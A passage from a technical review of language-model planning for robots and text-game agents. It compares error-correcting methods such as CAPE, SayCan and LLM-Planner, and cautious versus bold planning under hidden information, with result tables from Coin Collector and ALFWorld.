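If a robot has to be standing before it can walk, for example, the error can lead the model to propose standing up. The researchers tested the method on 100 household tasks in VirtualHome, and people judged whether the plans were correct. They also ran SayCan with perfect information about feasibility, and with information that was wrong 6 percent of the time. They derived this error rate from SayCan's results, in which 16 percent of plans failed and 35 percent of the errors came from the feasibility estimates.

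| Method | Executable plans | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Matching without correction | 72.5% | 38.2% |
| Trying other likely actions after a failure | 76.4% | 38.9% |
| SayCan, perfect feasibility information | 100% | 28.9% |
| SayCan, 6 percent of the information wrong | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| CAPE, reporting only that the step failed | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| CAPE, reporting the unmet precondition | 98.3% | 42.6% |
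| CAPE, also with examples and a new matching score | 96.3% | 49.6% |

Reporting only that a step had failed made almost all the plans executable. Naming the unmet precondition added little by itself, while the examples and the new matching score made more plans correct.

Raman and colleagues suggest that SayCan did poorly because feasible actions can lead away from the goal. The language model may give a low score to the action that would make the next useful step possible, because that action seems irrelevant. An error message draws attention to it. However, the comparison isn't exact, because their version of SayCan scored at most 1,500 of VirtualHome's more than 50,000 combinations of actions and objects at each step.

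CAPE still needs someone to supply the preconditions, or the robot has to discover them by trying actions and failing. That is acceptable when a failure does no harm, such as finding a door locked, but not when the robot might drop a glass.

### Actions that are only possibly applicable

A program can't list every applicable action without information about what is in the next room. When Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022) tested SayCan in simulated homes for *LLM-Planner*, they had to give it a list of every object in the home and what the robot could do with each one. In their own system, a language model instead writes a plan freely. If the robot gets stuck, the model revises the plan using a list of the objects seen so far.

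With step-by-step instructions, LLM-Planner completed 15.4 percent of tasks in unfamiliar homes, compared with 9.9 percent for SayCan. It made an average of 7 model calls per task, while SayCan made 22 because it scores the available skills at every step.

When facts are hidden, an agent can keep a set B of all the states it considers possible. A cautious agent takes only actions that are applicable in every one of them, which form the list

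⋂ A(s), for all s in B

If the real state is in B, every action on the cautious list will work. The proof for list-restricted choice still applies to this list, provided that the agent updates every state in B after each action and discards only those its observations rule out. A bold agent picks one state ŝ from B, assumes it is the real one, and uses the list A(ŝ). An action on that list is certain to work only if the assumption is right.

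Suppose the empty ferry is at l1 and has to fetch car c2, which is at either l2 or l3. The crew can see which cars are at a place only after arriving there.

- A cautious agent plans only the crossing to l2. On arrival it knows where the car is, so a second model call can plan the rest.
- A bold agent assumes that the car is at l2 and plans the whole trip in one call. If the car is at l3, boarding fails, and the agent needs a second call.

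If the car is at l2 with probability p, the cautious agent makes two calls and has no failures. The bold agent makes 2 − p calls and has 1 − p failures on average. Let C be the cost of a call and F the additional cost of a failed action. The bold agent is cheaper if

(1 − p)F < pC

Being bold is worthwhile only if the loss from a failure is less than one call at p = 0.5, or less than nine calls at p = 0.9.

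Finding even one possible state can be difficult. For card games, Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write a program that guesses the hidden history of the match. In gin rummy, only 54 percent of the program's guesses in new matches were consistent with what the player had seen.

### Cautious and bold agents compared

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* compares cautious and bold agents, both as planners and as formalizers that write PDDL. The cautious agents could use only facts they had read or observed, so they usually planned only as far as an intermediate goal, such as an unexplored room. The bold agents filled in the missing facts and planned all the way to the coin or object. When an action was rejected, both planned again from where they were.

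In the Coin Collector tasks, the agent knew where it was and which of nine rooms held the coin, but not how the rooms were connected. Some bold agents also received ten statistics, such as that room 3 is directly west of room 8 in 83 percent of cases. The researchers calculated these from the 100 test tasks, so the statistics were exactly right for those tasks.

The table averages the results of DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. A failed attempt is one that ended without reaching the goal, usually because the game rejected an action.

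| Method | Solved | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious planner | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Bold planner | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Bold planner with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cautious formalizer | 92% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Bold formalizer | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Bold formalizer with statistics | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

With the statistics, the bold agents made about 40 percent fewer calls than the cautious ones. Without the statistics, they made only 13 percent fewer calls as planners and 19 percent fewer as formalizers, and had far more failures.

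With statistics, bold planners saved 1.8 calls per task but had 1.5 more failures. Being bold was therefore worthwhile only if one failure was less bad than about 1.2 extra calls. Without statistics, that threshold was about 0.2 calls.

The 40 percent reduction comes from both boldness and access to the statistics, which the cautious agents never received. A cautious agent could have used them to choose which room to explore first while still moving only through connections it had seen. The researchers count this as a form of commitment too, but left it for future work.

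The second set of tasks used a simplified version of ALFWorld, a household simulation. The agent had to move an object to a place in another room without knowing how the five rooms were connected or what they contained. It received no statistics, but the objects were in realistic places, so a model could use common sense to guess where they were.

| Model and method | Solved | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
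|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash, cautious planner | 100% | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, bold planner | 98% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, cautious formalizer | 63% | 11.6 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-Flash, bold formalizer | 75% | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, cautious planner | 100% | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, bold planner | 100% | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, cautious formalizer | 30% | 5.3 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, bold formalizer | 26% | 3.1 | 6.2 |

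The planners showed the same trade-off as before, except that in a test with only ten tasks, Gemini 3 Flash made slightly fewer calls as a cautious planner than as a bold one. The formalizers did much worse, and the cautious ones had more failed attempts than the bold ones.

A model that is cautious about hidden facts can still get known facts wrong. In Coin Collector, DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.59 failures per task as a cautious formalizer, and 1.52 of those came from giving the wrong location for the agent in the problem file. Typically, the model had copied the starting room instead of updating the agent's location.

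The bold formalizers treated the statistics almost as facts, often writing likely connections into the problem file, and relied much more on high percentages than on low ones. Some of this is reasonable, since a bold agent has to guess and ordinary PDDL can't state that a connection is 83 percent likely. But a plan that depends on three such connections would work only 57 percent of the time if they were independent.

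Guesses that contradict known facts are harder to justify. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes restored a likely connection that it had already found to be missing. With the statistics, its failures from contradicting known connections rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per task. Even when the description already listed every connection, adding the statistics lowered DeepSeek-Flash's success as a bold formalizer from 100 to 94 percent and Gemini's from 98 to 91 percent. The researchers didn't test inaccurate statistics, which would probably cause more failures.

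An agent can also start boldly and become cautious after a set number of failures. With statistics, this reduced the Gemini planner's failures from 1.5 to 1.1 per task and raised its calls from 2.5 to 2.9, still well below the cautious version's 4.4. But as a formalizer, DeepSeek-Flash failed slightly more often with this method than when it was always bold. The researchers recommend bold planning when the available information is reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, as in browsing a familiar website, and cautious planning when a failure is expensive, as in a laboratory experiment.
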